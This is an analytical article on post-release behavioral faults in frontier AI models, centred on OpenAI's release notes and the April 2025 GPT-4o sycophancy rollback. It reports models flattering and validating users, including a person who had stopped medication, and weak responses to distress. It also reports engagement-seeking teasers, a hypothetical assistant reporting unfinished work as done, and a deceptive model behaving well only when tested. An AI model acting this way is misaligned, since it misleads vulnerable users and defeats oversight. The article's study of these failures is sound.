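# How often frontier AI models turn out to have serious behavioral problems after public release

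## What counts as a serious problem found after release

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that was among the most capable available when its developer released it. The best known belong to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families. Before releasing a new model, developers run benchmarks, have experts talk to it at length, and try to provoke it into dangerous answers, but some behavioral faults still get through. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The results of tests before release had generally looked good, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

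No public body has tracked how often frontier AI models turn out to have serious behavioral problems after release, or how serious those problems tend to be, since ChatGPT opened to the public in late 2022. Specialists also don't agree on what to count. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. A count therefore needs its own rules, and those rules depend on how a chat model works, since a fault can be in several different places.

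### How a chat model is built and served

A chat model uses its weights, which are billions of numbers, to calculate a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that might come next in a text. The developer sets these numbers by training the model to predict enormous quantities of existing text, then fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, and then training it by reward. In the reward stage, as OpenAI describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative strength affects how the model behaves. OpenAI's early view of the GPT-4o case was that a new signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had combined with other changes to weaken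 the signal that kept flattery in check.

ChatGPT and Claude consist of more than model weights. The developer places a system prompt, a set of written instructions, ahead of every conversation, and filters screen what goes in and what comes out. Serving software sends each request to a machine, runs the calculation and picks the words, partly by chance. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Claude's software keeps only the most likely words, those whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and draws one of them at random. The models run on tens of chips or more, so even ranking the candidate words requires coordinating calculations across them. In August 2025, a mistake in the serving setup put Thai or Chinese characters into some of Claude's answers to English questions, although its weights had not changed.

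A fault's cause location is the layer where it arose: the weights, the instructions, the filters, or the serving and product software. This location often determines which users encounter the fault. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a default setting, a caching bug and an instruction in the system prompt. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

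A developer can repair a fault by changing a different part of the system from the one where the fault lies. GPT-4o's flattery came from training and so lay in the weights, but OpenAI first rewrote parts of the system prompt, which it could do in one night, and then restored the old weights. Engineers call replacing a released version with an earlier one a rollback. A behavioral fix is any change a developer makes to correct a fault in behavior, whether by retraining, rollback, new instructions, filters or repaired serving software.

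### Corrections after release

Much of the thinking about such fixes goes back to *Deployment corrections*, a paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They noted that researchers had written much about testing models before release but very little about what a developer should do when the tests miss something. They expected tests to miss problems for several reasons. Testing tools were immature, and a general-purpose model had too many possible uses to cover. Certain dangers appear only when a model interacts with other systems or with people determined to misuse it, and some harms take time to develop. A deceptive model might also recognize a test and behave well during it. Finally, a model can change after testing, because its developer updates it or because outsiders find ways to extend its abilities, such as connecting it to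 new tools.

Their answer was a toolbox with five compartments, which a developer can combine according to the danger:

- restrictions on users, such as blocking particular people or keeping access only for an approved list;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
- restrictions on capabilities or features, which include filtering outputs, shortening the text a model can take into account, and further training to steer it away from dangerous answers;
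- restrictions on use, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on browsing the web;
- shutdown, from withdrawing the model from the market to destroying it.

In earlier cases, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because of made-up content. O'Brien and colleagues noted that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it, and worried that companies might hesitate to withdraw a model once many products relied on it. They also expected commercial pressure to discourage caution, since a company that withdraws a model may lose customers to one that does not.

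The paper is about catastrophic risk, so nearly all the tools it lists limit what people can do with a model. It has no separate entry for rewriting a system prompt, the quickest remedy in the GPT-4o case, and it mentions rollback only in passing, under shutdown. Repair comes in the last of its four stages of response (preparation, monitoring, execution, recovery). A count of ordinary behavioral faults has to give repair a much larger role.

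European rules have since adopted some of the same measures. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for the most advanced general-purpose models, commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, as necessary, if they can no longer judge its risks acceptable. The code also lists filters and retraining as examples of safety measures. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, the Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

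All of this assumes that the developer still controls access. O'Brien and colleagues excluded models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody could enforce the restrictions. A frozen copy is a copy of a model's weights that receives no later fixes, such as one that a user has downloaded, a thief has stolen, or a business customer has pinned so that its software keeps working the same way. Pinned copies are a partial exception to the lack of fixes. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a given model name will stay fixed, but the safety filters and routing software around them can still change.

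### Launches, snapshots and episodes

Launch means the day a named model first became available to the general public, in an app or through an API. Trials with invited testers don't count. The AI Act has a similar term, "placing on the market", which the European Commission explains as making a model available for the first time.

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model's weights. One name may cover one snapshot or many, depending on where people use the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5* documentation lists a dated snapshot beside the general name so that API customers can keep using one version. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, said in a June 2025 comment, reproduced in Willison (2025), that the company never silently changes a model in the API and gives any changed model a new name. He made one explicit exception, for a name that always pointed to the latest GPT-4o in ChatGPT. In the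 ChatGPT app, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year without changing its name. GPT-4o therefore had one launch but several snapshots, any of which could have introduced a fault.

A behavioral problem is a recurring fault in what a model says or does. An episode is one such problem in one model or product, together with the reports of it and the fix. Each episode counts once, no matter how many people complain or newspapers cover it.

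### Three tests

A behavioral fault counts as a serious problem found after release if it recurs, the developer had not disclosed it at release, and the developer changed something in response. Outages, leaks of customers' conversations, and missing features are excluded because they are not faults in the model's behavior.

A problem must recur to count, which excludes a single bad answer. An example is a screenshot of a model insisting that Lyon is the capital of France, when nobody can reproduce the answer. Models generate words partly by chance, so any model will produce a few answers like this. A recurring problem can still be rare. One of the faults that Anthropic found in the summer of 2025 affected about 0.8% of requests to one of its models at first. Low rates make the test hard to apply while events are still unfolding. Anthropic had difficulty telling the first complaints that August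 apart from ordinary user feedback, and opened an investigation only when they grew more frequent and persisted.

A limitation that the developer disclosed at release does not count as a problem found afterward. For example, if the launch notes for a new model warn that its Icelandic is poor, later complaints about its Icelandic do not count, even if an update improves it two months later. A general notice that the model "can make mistakes" is not treated as disclosure, because it would rule out every problem. Anthropic said when it launched Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 that the model tended to be wordy, so its wordiness does not count. To curb the wordiness, the company had added length limits to Claude Code's system prompt, which turned out to hurt the quality of the code. Nobody had announced that effect, so disclosure does not rule it out. Anthropic removed the limits four days later.

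The requirement that the developer respond is the most debatable of the three. If users complain for weeks that a model lectures them and the developer changes nothing, the complaint doesn't count as a serious problem. The lecturing may be a real fault or a matter of taste, and a change by the developer is decent evidence that the people who know the system best took the complaint seriously. But the requirement lowers the count by an unknown amount, and a developer that never responded to complaints would have no problems counted against it. Withdrawing a model counts as a response, even though it doesn't fix the model.

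### Four dates and four levels of severity

Each episode has four dates: when the fault went live, when someone first reported it publicly, when the developer acknowledged it, and when the developer fixed it. The gap between the first two dates measures how long the fault went unnoticed, or at least publicly unreported. The later gaps depend more on the developer.

Even a well-documented case leaves choices about which dates to use. OpenAI began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday and started the rollback on Monday, which took about a day. The fault therefore went live on April 24 or 25. The fix came on April 27 if the system prompt change counts as a partial remedy, or around April 29 if only the complete rollback counts. OpenAI gave no date for the first public complaint, so that date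 has to come from other records. Time since the model's launch is a separate measure, since GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for eleven months, while this fault lasted less than a week. A fix can also come before the developer's full explanation, as when Anthropic repaired all three of the Claude Code faults by April 20, 2026, three days before it published its account of them.

Signatories of the European Commission's code keep similar records for serious incidents, and report the start and end dates, or the best approximation, the root cause and what they did in response. One of the code's recitals, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, gives a reason to start early, which is that relevant information may already be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of an incident. This problem is worse for anyone reconstructing dates from public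 sources years later.

Severity has four levels. The examples are invented.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Odd or annoying | After an update, a model works a remark about otters into most of its answers. |
| 2 | Degraded or misleading work | A coding assistant leaves out the last part of long files and reports the job as finished. |
| 3 | Could plausibly cause injury, serious loss or abuse | A model repeatedly tells people who have missed a dose of heart medicine to take a double one. |
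| 4 | Serious harm documented and linked to the fault | A patient follows that advice and ends up in hospital, and an inquiry traces the overdose to the model's answer. |

"Serious" means level 3 or 4. Level 2 problems are included in a separate, wider count because bad work can cause people large losses without putting anyone in danger. The two heart-medicine examples describe the same fault, but one is level 4 because a patient acted on the advice and somebody then investigated. The number of level 4 episodes therefore depends on luck and the quality of record-keeping as well as on how models behave. Wei and Heim similarly distinguish "near misses", which could have caused harm but did not, from "harm events", and separate both from "issues", the underlying flaws that may lead to either. Level 3 includes both issues and near misses, provided the danger is plausible. Official scales use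 different categories, some of them based on type of harm.

### The base rate

A base rate is how common something is in a whole group, before one knows anything particular about a given member. Here it is the share of launched models that later had at least one qualifying episode:

base rate = launched models with at least one qualifying episode ÷ all launched models

Both the numerator and the denominator of the rate are open to dispute. The denominator depends on what counts as a model. OpenAI released GPT-5 to API customers in three sizes, and *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as "a system of reasoning, non-reasoning, and router models". The release could be counted as one model, three, or more. Counting every snapshot as a separate model would make the denominator much larger and probably lower the rate, since most snapshots have no known problems. Models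 have also been public for different lengths of time, so the rate needs a statistical correction.

The number of models counted as having serious problems depends on what developers and users make public. OpenAI conceded that it had not proactively announced the April 2025 update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little about them. The company could have fixed a milder fault with as little notice. Public incident databases fill only part of the gap. Wei and Heim note that these databases rely on voluntary submissions, lack support from industry and government, and often lack the detail needed to learn from a case. Whether a run of trouble is treated as one problem or several matters less for the base rate, because a model counts once however many episodes it has. For example, Anthropic's engineers found three bugs behind what users experienced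 as one bad month in August 2025.

The base rate depends on which models and problems are counted, as a hypothetical example shows. If developers launch 20 models and 6 later have publicly documented serious problems, the base rate is 30%. Counting 10 smaller, trouble-free versions as separate launches lowers it to 20%. If only the original 20 are counted, but developers quietly fixed serious faults in 3 more of them, including those 3 raises the rate to 45%.

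## What release notes and changelogs record

AI developers announce many changes to their models in release notes, which are dated lists of what is new. OpenAI keeps one list for its models and a longer one for the ChatGPT app. The model list, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), is close to a public log of repairs because it includes updates to existing models as well as new ones. It had 47 entries between July 18, 2024, when OpenAI introduced GPT-4o mini, and August 18, 2026. A copy kept by a service that collects software announcements, Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), has ten more, the last from November 24, 2026, for a total of 57. The list begins almost 20 months after ChatGPT opened to the public, so it doesn't cover anything that went wrong in 2023.

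### Sorting the 57 entries

The table groups entries according to OpenAI's own wording. An entry is a behavioral fix if OpenAI identifies a fault, even indirectly. It is a style change if OpenAI altered an existing model's answers without indicating a fault in them. Features are new tools and abilities. Launches include making an existing model available in a new place. All five policy texts are revisions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

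| Group | Entries | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 23 | 40% | GPT-5.4 Thinking arrives in ChatGPT (March 5, 2026) |
| Feature | 8 | 14% | ChatGPT can carry out tasks at a set time (January 14, 2025) |
| Style change | 8 | 14% | GPT-5.2 Instant gets a more conversational personality (January 22, 2026) |
| Behavioral fix | 7 | 12% | OpenAI withdraws a snapshot of o4-mini (June 6, 2025) |
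| Retirement | 6 | 11% | GPT-5.1 models leave ChatGPT (March 11, 2026) |
| Policy text | 5 | 9% | The Model Spec gains principles for users under 18 (December 18, 2025) |

Two of the seven fixes concern GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew the flattering version. On May 12, 2025, it made a small repair, rewriting the system instructions so that the model would call the image generator when a user wanted a picture, which the model evidently had not always done. That repair passes the three tests, at level 2 at most.

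Several entries could reasonably go in another group. The GPT-4o update of January 29, 2025 brought newer knowledge, better image analysis and more emoji, and is listed as a feature because most of it concerned abilities. Two entries from 2024 are listed as style changes by default because OpenAI did not explain what had changed. In May 2026 the company promised fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses" from GPT-5.5 Instant, and another reader might call that a fix. Two entries about GPT-6.2, dated November 17 and 18, 2026, may be one announcement that OpenAI revised, in which case the list has 56 entries and 22 launches.

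The number of fixes is therefore uncertain. OpenAI admitted a problem in only three entries: the GPT-4o withdrawal, the o4-mini withdrawal and a mistaken setting in GPT-5.2. If all eight style changes and the one launch that OpenAI presented as an improvement in tone were really fixes, the total would be 16. Behavioral fixes make up between 5% and 28% of entries, with 12% as the most natural reading.

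Dividing the seven fixes by the 23 launches would not give a sound base rate, because the launch entries do not match model launches one for one. Some entries are not strictly launches. GPT-4.1, for instance, had been available through the API for a month before it came to ChatGPT. Other entries introduce two models at once. The model list also includes a fix for GPT-6 but has no launch entry for it, or for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. OpenAI announced all four in its separate list for the app, *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

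### Five faults and their dates

None of the seven fix entries includes the date of the first public complaint, so that date must come from another source. The other three dates are easier to find or estimate. In the table, "probably" marks a start date based on the assumption that the fault was present from the model's launch.

| Fault | Went live | Acknowledged | Fix began | Level | Cause location |
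|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini: more content flags | May 31, 2025 or later | June 6, 2025 | June 6, 2025 | Unclear, possibly 3 | Probably weights |
| GPT-5 Instant: weak response to distress | Probably August 7, 2025 | By October 3, 2025 | October 3, 2025 | 3 | Probably weights |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking: too little thinking time | January 10, 2026 | February 4, 2026 | February 4, 2026 | 2 | Product settings |
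| GPT-5.3 Instant: teaser phrases | Probably March 3, 2026 | March 16, 2026 | March 16, 2026 | 1 | Not stated |
| GPT-6: flattery | Probably October 7 or 8, 2026 | October 29, 2026 | October 29, 2026 | 1, possibly 2 | Not stated |

OpenAI reported in a single sentence that it had rolled back a new snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers). It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's responses, but automated monitoring then found an increase in content flags, which are automatic marks on text that may break a company's content rules. Of the seven fixes, this is the only one for which OpenAI credited its own monitoring with finding the problem.

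The episode passes all three tests. A measurable increase in flags implies that the fault recurred across many conversations, OpenAI had not disclosed it, and the company withdrew the snapshot. Severity is harder to judge because OpenAI published neither the size of the increase nor the kind of content flagged. Flags for swearing would suggest level 1, and flags for advice on self-harm would suggest level 3. The episode should therefore be counted as serious only in an upper estimate. OpenAI had also never announced this snapshot in the model list, so the list would contain no sign of it if it had behaved well.

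GPT-5.2 Thinking, another reasoning model, let users choose how long it worked on a question. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update shortened the Extended setting by mistake, so users who had asked for longer thinking got less of it until OpenAI restored the setting on February 4, 25 days later. The mistake is a clear level 2 episode that passes all three tests.

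The deliberate cut to Standard thinking probably reached more people than the mistake did, because OpenAI had made Standard the default for its reasoning models in September 2025. Neither of the company's lists has a January entry announcing the cut. OpenAI first mentioned it in the February 4 entry about the mistake, along with a further small cut to Standard made the day before. OpenAI considered the change an improvement and kept it, so it does not meet the requirement that the developer correct something.

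The distress update of October 3, 2025 is the most serious of the five and the least explicit about what had been wrong. With advice from mental health experts, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognize signs of emotional distress more accurately, calm the conversation and direct people to crisis services where appropriate. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Instant now performed as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these questions, and that before the update it had been sending sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models. Both statements imply that GPT-5 Instant had been worse, though OpenAI did not write that the model had been handling such conversations badly.

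A safety improvement doesn't by itself prove an earlier fault, but OpenAI also redirected people in acute distress from its default model to other models, presumably because it had decided that the default wasn't good enough for them. On that reading, the episode passes the three tests at level 3, since a poor answer to someone in crisis could plausibly contribute to an injury. Its start date is less certain, because the weakness may predate GPT-5, which launched on August 7, 2025. OpenAI updated its written policy after the retraining, extending the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania on October 27.

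Two smaller cases concern conversational style. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, and 13 days later updated it to reduce teasers at the end of answers, such as "You'll never believe…", that invite another question. The behavior passes at level 1 because it recurred, OpenAI hadn't disclosed it, and the company changed it. The fix may have been incomplete, since OpenAI promised fewer unnecessary follow-up questions when GPT-5.5 Instant replaced the model in May.

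OpenAI updated GPT-6 on October 29, 2026, about three weeks after the model reached ChatGPT's main chat screen. According to Releasebot, the update made answers more concise and less flattering for users who were not signed in or were on the Free plan or Go, the cheapest subscription. On the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, it affected only the model that takes over when a user runs out of GPT-6 messages. At launch, Free and Go users had been given GPT-6 Luna, and Plus and Pro users GPT-6 Sol, so the fault was probably in Luna. The fault passes the three tests. It is level 1 because excess praise is annoying, but it becomes level 2 if it leads people to overrate poor work. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o eighteen months earlier and was still correcting the same tendency in a new model.

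### The removal of the router

A developer can also reverse part of a release without repairing a fault. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the main new feature in ChatGPT was a router, which decided whether a fast model or a reasoning model should answer each question. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for Free and Go users, a change it noted at the end of its GPT-5.2 announcement. These users would now get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose Thinking from a menu. Plus and Pro users kept the router, but OpenAI moved the control for it into a configuration menu in March 2026. On September 14, 2026, it ended automatic switching for them too, except where ChatGPT switches for safety reasons.

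These steps rolled back a central feature of the GPT-5 launch, but they may not have been a behavioral fix. OpenAI said in December that the goal was to maximize choice, and it described no fault in the router. A company might also remove a router to save computing power or shorten waiting times. The safety exception suggests that OpenAI still trusted automatic switching in conversations where a bad answer could do the most damage. The change could even have made answers worse for free users who ask hard questions and never open the menu.

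The removal does not count as an episode because it lacks an identified fault that recurred. It would count if other evidence showed that the router often chose the wrong model and that OpenAI removed it for that reason. On August 12, 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to the model menu for all paying users, five days after GPT-5 replaced it as the default. This earlier reversal does not count either, because it restored a model people missed but did not change how GPT-5 behaved.

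### What "improved tone" can cover

A phrase like "improved tone" may describe a repair. OpenAI presented GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 as a model with better tone and fewer unnecessary caveats. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, users had complained on Reddit that ChatGPT assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information and kept reminding them to "take a breath". Some canceled their subscriptions. OpenAI mentioned user feedback in its entry but did not say that people had found the earlier model condescending. The sorted list includes the entry as a launch but omits the level 1 fault that users had complained about in the earlier model.

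Release notes can also describe a faulty update in favorable terms. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI described the new GPT-4o as more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. Four days later, it withdrew that version, which had been flattering users.

Tone has no correct setting, which is part of the difficulty. In January 2025 OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o more enthusiastic with emoji and invited users to respond. By late March, it listed fewer emoji among the model's improvements. When it launched GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it promised to cut "gratuitous" ones. The notes are compatible with more than one explanation, since the January change may have been a mistake that took two months to correct, or tastes at the company may have shifted.

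Release notes are sometimes vague because the developer cannot describe a change precisely, not because it is hiding something. In August 2024, after an update to GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, OpenAI wrote that it would have liked to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. A developer in that position will also have trouble saying what the update fixed.

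Claims about accuracy are ambiguous in the same way, and the ambiguity matters more. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), published on August 6, four weeks after the model arrived in ChatGPT, announced an update to make it "more reliable with facts". This could describe the ordinary improvement customers expect from any update, or the repair of a level 2 fault, such as a tendency to invent details that was discovered only after launch. Readers can't tell which without error rates from before and after the update.

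OpenAI has sometimes been more direct about why it changed a model. Eight days after launching GPT-5, it said it had made the model's default personality warmer because users found the first version too reserved and professional. It added that its internal tests showed no increase in flattery. The change counts as a level 1 behavioral fix under the sorting rules. It is missing from the table only because OpenAI put it in the ChatGPT list rather than the model list.

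### Fixes missing from one list or both

Comparing OpenAI's two lists gives a rough idea of how complete they are. Four of the seven fixes in the model list also appear in the ChatGPT list: the GPT-4o withdrawal, the distress update, the thinking-time correction and the removal of teasers. The o4-mini rollback and the image-generator repair do not, and the GPT-6 flattery update had not appeared there by the end of October 2026. The ChatGPT list has at least two fixes that the model list lacks. These are the warmer GPT-5 and a January 20, 2026 fix for a bug that sometimes made OpenAI's voice mode repeat a user's custom instructions back to them.

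Biologists use overlaps of this kind to estimate the size of an animal population from two incomplete counts. If the two lists were independent samples of the same fixes, the estimated total would be

fixes in the model list × fixes in the ChatGPT list ÷ fixes in both = 7 × 6 ÷ 4 = 10.5

Together the lists contain nine different fixes, so the estimate implies that one or two more appear in neither. But the estimate assumes that the lists are independent, which is a poor assumption because the same company writes both and a well-known fault is more likely to reach both. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The calculation also covers only the kinds of fix that OpenAI is willing to announce. Ten or eleven is therefore best read as a minimum for mid-2024 to late 2026.

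A stricter test is to check both lists for faults known from other sources. Both include the flattering version of GPT-4o. Neither includes four other faults that OpenAI acknowledged elsewhere: GPT-4's reluctance to finish long tasks in late 2023, the gibberish that ChatGPT produced for some hours in February 2024, the failure of the router on GPT-5's first day, and some GPT-5 models' habit of bringing up goblins. The first two happened before the model list began, but the ChatGPT list already existed. The only trace of the goblin habit is the removal of a preset style called Nerdy on March 17, 2026. OpenAI later linked the style to the habit, but at the time it gave simpler options and better responses as its reasons.

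These five faults were handpicked, so one in five is not a measured disclosure rate. Still, they are among the best-known faults in ChatGPT's history, and someone who relied on the release notes would have missed most of them. OpenAI's announcement labels don't help. Its combined product log, available in Filipino as *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), has labels for products that have become generally available and products being discontinued, but none of the entries from November 10 to 13, 2026 has a label for a repair.

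### The records of Anthropic, Google and xAI

Other developers keep different kinds of records. Anthropic has published dated versions of the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, and it maintains a version-by-version changelog for Claude Code. Google's update pages for Gemini mostly list new features and models. xAI began posting the system prompts for its chatbot Grok in a public code repository in May 2025, after someone altered a prompt without authorization.

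For faults in a model's instructions, published prompts are better evidence than release notes, because anyone can compare two versions and see exactly which words changed. In July 2025, for example, outsiders could see that xAI had deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. But published prompts don't include the developer's reasons for a change, and they don't show a fault in the weights or the serving software unless the developer adds an instruction to try to suppress it. They also don't cover every product. Anthropic's published prompts are those of the Claude apps, but one of the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 came from an instruction in Claude Code's own prompt.

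The Claude Code changelog is detailed, and many of its lines begin with "Fixed", but most of those lines concern the program around the model, such as a crash or a display error, rather than the model's behavior. Counting them would give Anthropic a very large number of fixes, while counting fixes on Google's feature pages would give a number close to zero. Neither number would be comparable with OpenAI's seven, and a ranking of the four companies by recorded fixes would mainly reflect how each one writes its notes.

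## Developers' postmortems of faults that came from training

A postmortem is a developer's published account of how a fault arose, why tests missed it and what the company changed afterward. OpenAI published postmortems of GPT-4o's flattery and of some GPT-5 models' habit of mentioning goblins. Both faults came from rewards used in training.

### What went into the April 2025 update

OpenAI's engineers usually tested many small changes to GPT-4o's training separately, then combined the promising ones in a single model. The April update included changes to how the model learned from user feedback, how it used memory (details saved from a person's earlier conversations) and how recent its data was. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own.

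The feedback change was the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to favor answers that agree with them. A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how such a reward can weaken another one. Suppose someone asks about a doubtful business idea. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on expected ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight given to ratings, then

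reward = (1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × ratings score

At a weight of 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.74 and the flattering answer 0.66, but at 0.5 the frank answer scores 0.65 and the flattering answer 0.75. The flattering answer scores higher once the weight passes one third, and training then makes flattery more likely even though the main signal has not changed. OpenAI did not publish the real weights. It also said that memory had made flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

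### Good test results and uneasy testers

OpenAI checked each update in four main ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious people, plus questions on suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Good |
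| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions after long conversations | Some testers thought the model felt slightly off |

OpenAI gave the most weight to the A/B test, in which some users get a new version and others keep the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers built many candidate versions and tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores on users. A version known internally as HH stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

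This result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by the same kind of rating. A model that had only become better at pleasing people would also have done well. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Fortune, compared the case to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that won taste tests and then annoyed customers. Piper guessed that a flattering answer wins a side-by-side comparison but that people hate flattery when it is everywhere. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

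None of the checks before launch measured flattery specifically. OpenAI was researching related matters, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process. Its tests for made-up facts and deception served mainly to track progress, and a poor result would not directly stop a release. Yet its Model Spec already included an instruction not to flatter, and Anthropic had developed a test for flattery in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries noted.

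Accounts differ on how clearly the human testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged flattery during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But the warning was more specific in the newspaper's version, which makes OpenAI's decision harder to defend. The company chose to trust the users' response over its testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

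### From prompt patch to rollback

People began complaining as soon as they got the update. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced that it improved the model's "intelligence and personality", but The Decoder (2025) reported on April 26 that he also admitted it "glazes too much", meaning it flatters people too much. The first complaints and the first acknowledgment both came within about two days of the start of the release.

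OpenAI watched how people used the new version over the weekend, changed the system prompt on Sunday night, and began the rollback on Monday. Engineers spread the rollback over about a day to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first. Altman said on Tuesday that the company was still restoring it for paying subscribers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

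The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as writing that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The main cause was still in the weights, since OpenAI went on to replace them after changing the prompt.

Sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an item in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, identified it as a version from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified it as one from late March 2025, known internally as GG. The March version is more likely, because their account rests on interviews inside the company and OpenAI described the restored model as the previous one. OpenAI's release notes also list an update on March 27.

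GG also flattered people. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to the investigation, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the March gains in math, science and coding. The rollback removed the most extreme version of the fault but left a milder one in the default model until GPT-5 replaced that model in August.

### How serious the flattery was

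Many of the examples that users posted were funny, such as ChatGPT's encouragement for a "soggy cereal cafe", but others were not. When someone claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Georgetown Law also listed reports that ChatGPT had endorsed a user's decision to stop medication and allegedly supported plans for terrorism. Some of these users were probably testing the model, but the episode is level 3 because a person in a real crisis could have received the same kind of answer.

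Whether it reached level 4 depends on when the episode begins and ends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. But the reporters described harm across the spring and summer, and did not attribute these cases to the few days of HH. One of those who died, California teenager Adam Raine, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, weeks before the update. His parents have sued OpenAI.

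Level 3 is the right rating if the episode includes only the April update. The case for level 4 is much stronger if the episode includes GPT-4o's flattery from March to August, although a lawsuit is only an allegation. Either way, GPT-4o counts once as a model with a serious problem.

### Did OpenAI release the update too early?

Georgetown Law's brief, by four former technology officials in US government agencies, concluded that the update was premature. OpenAI's rules prohibited flattery, but the company had no launch test for it and overrode the testers who sensed a problem. The brief also noted that many safety researchers had left OpenAI over the previous year, and it cited a Financial Times report that the company had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. This background is weaker evidence, because more time would not have helped much if nobody had used it to test for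 flattery.

OpenAI accepted that it should not have released the update, but argued that no set of tests will catch everything. It wrote that real-world use helps to show what is wrong with subtle matters such as tone, and what matters most to people. Compliments that seem kind in one answer may become unbearable, or dangerous, over weeks of daily conversation, and a short trial is badly suited to detecting this.

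The argument is sound in general but doesn't excuse this release. OpenAI knew flattery was a risk, another company had already built a test for it, and ordinary users recognized it almost immediately. Real use had also produced a warning in March, when Altman and other leaders received a run of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence campaigns but not for signs of psychological distress, so the company was poorly placed to learn from real use.

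OpenAI promised to treat behavioral problems, including those involving deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for flattery, let volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In July 2025, Georgetown Law observed that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify its fixes.

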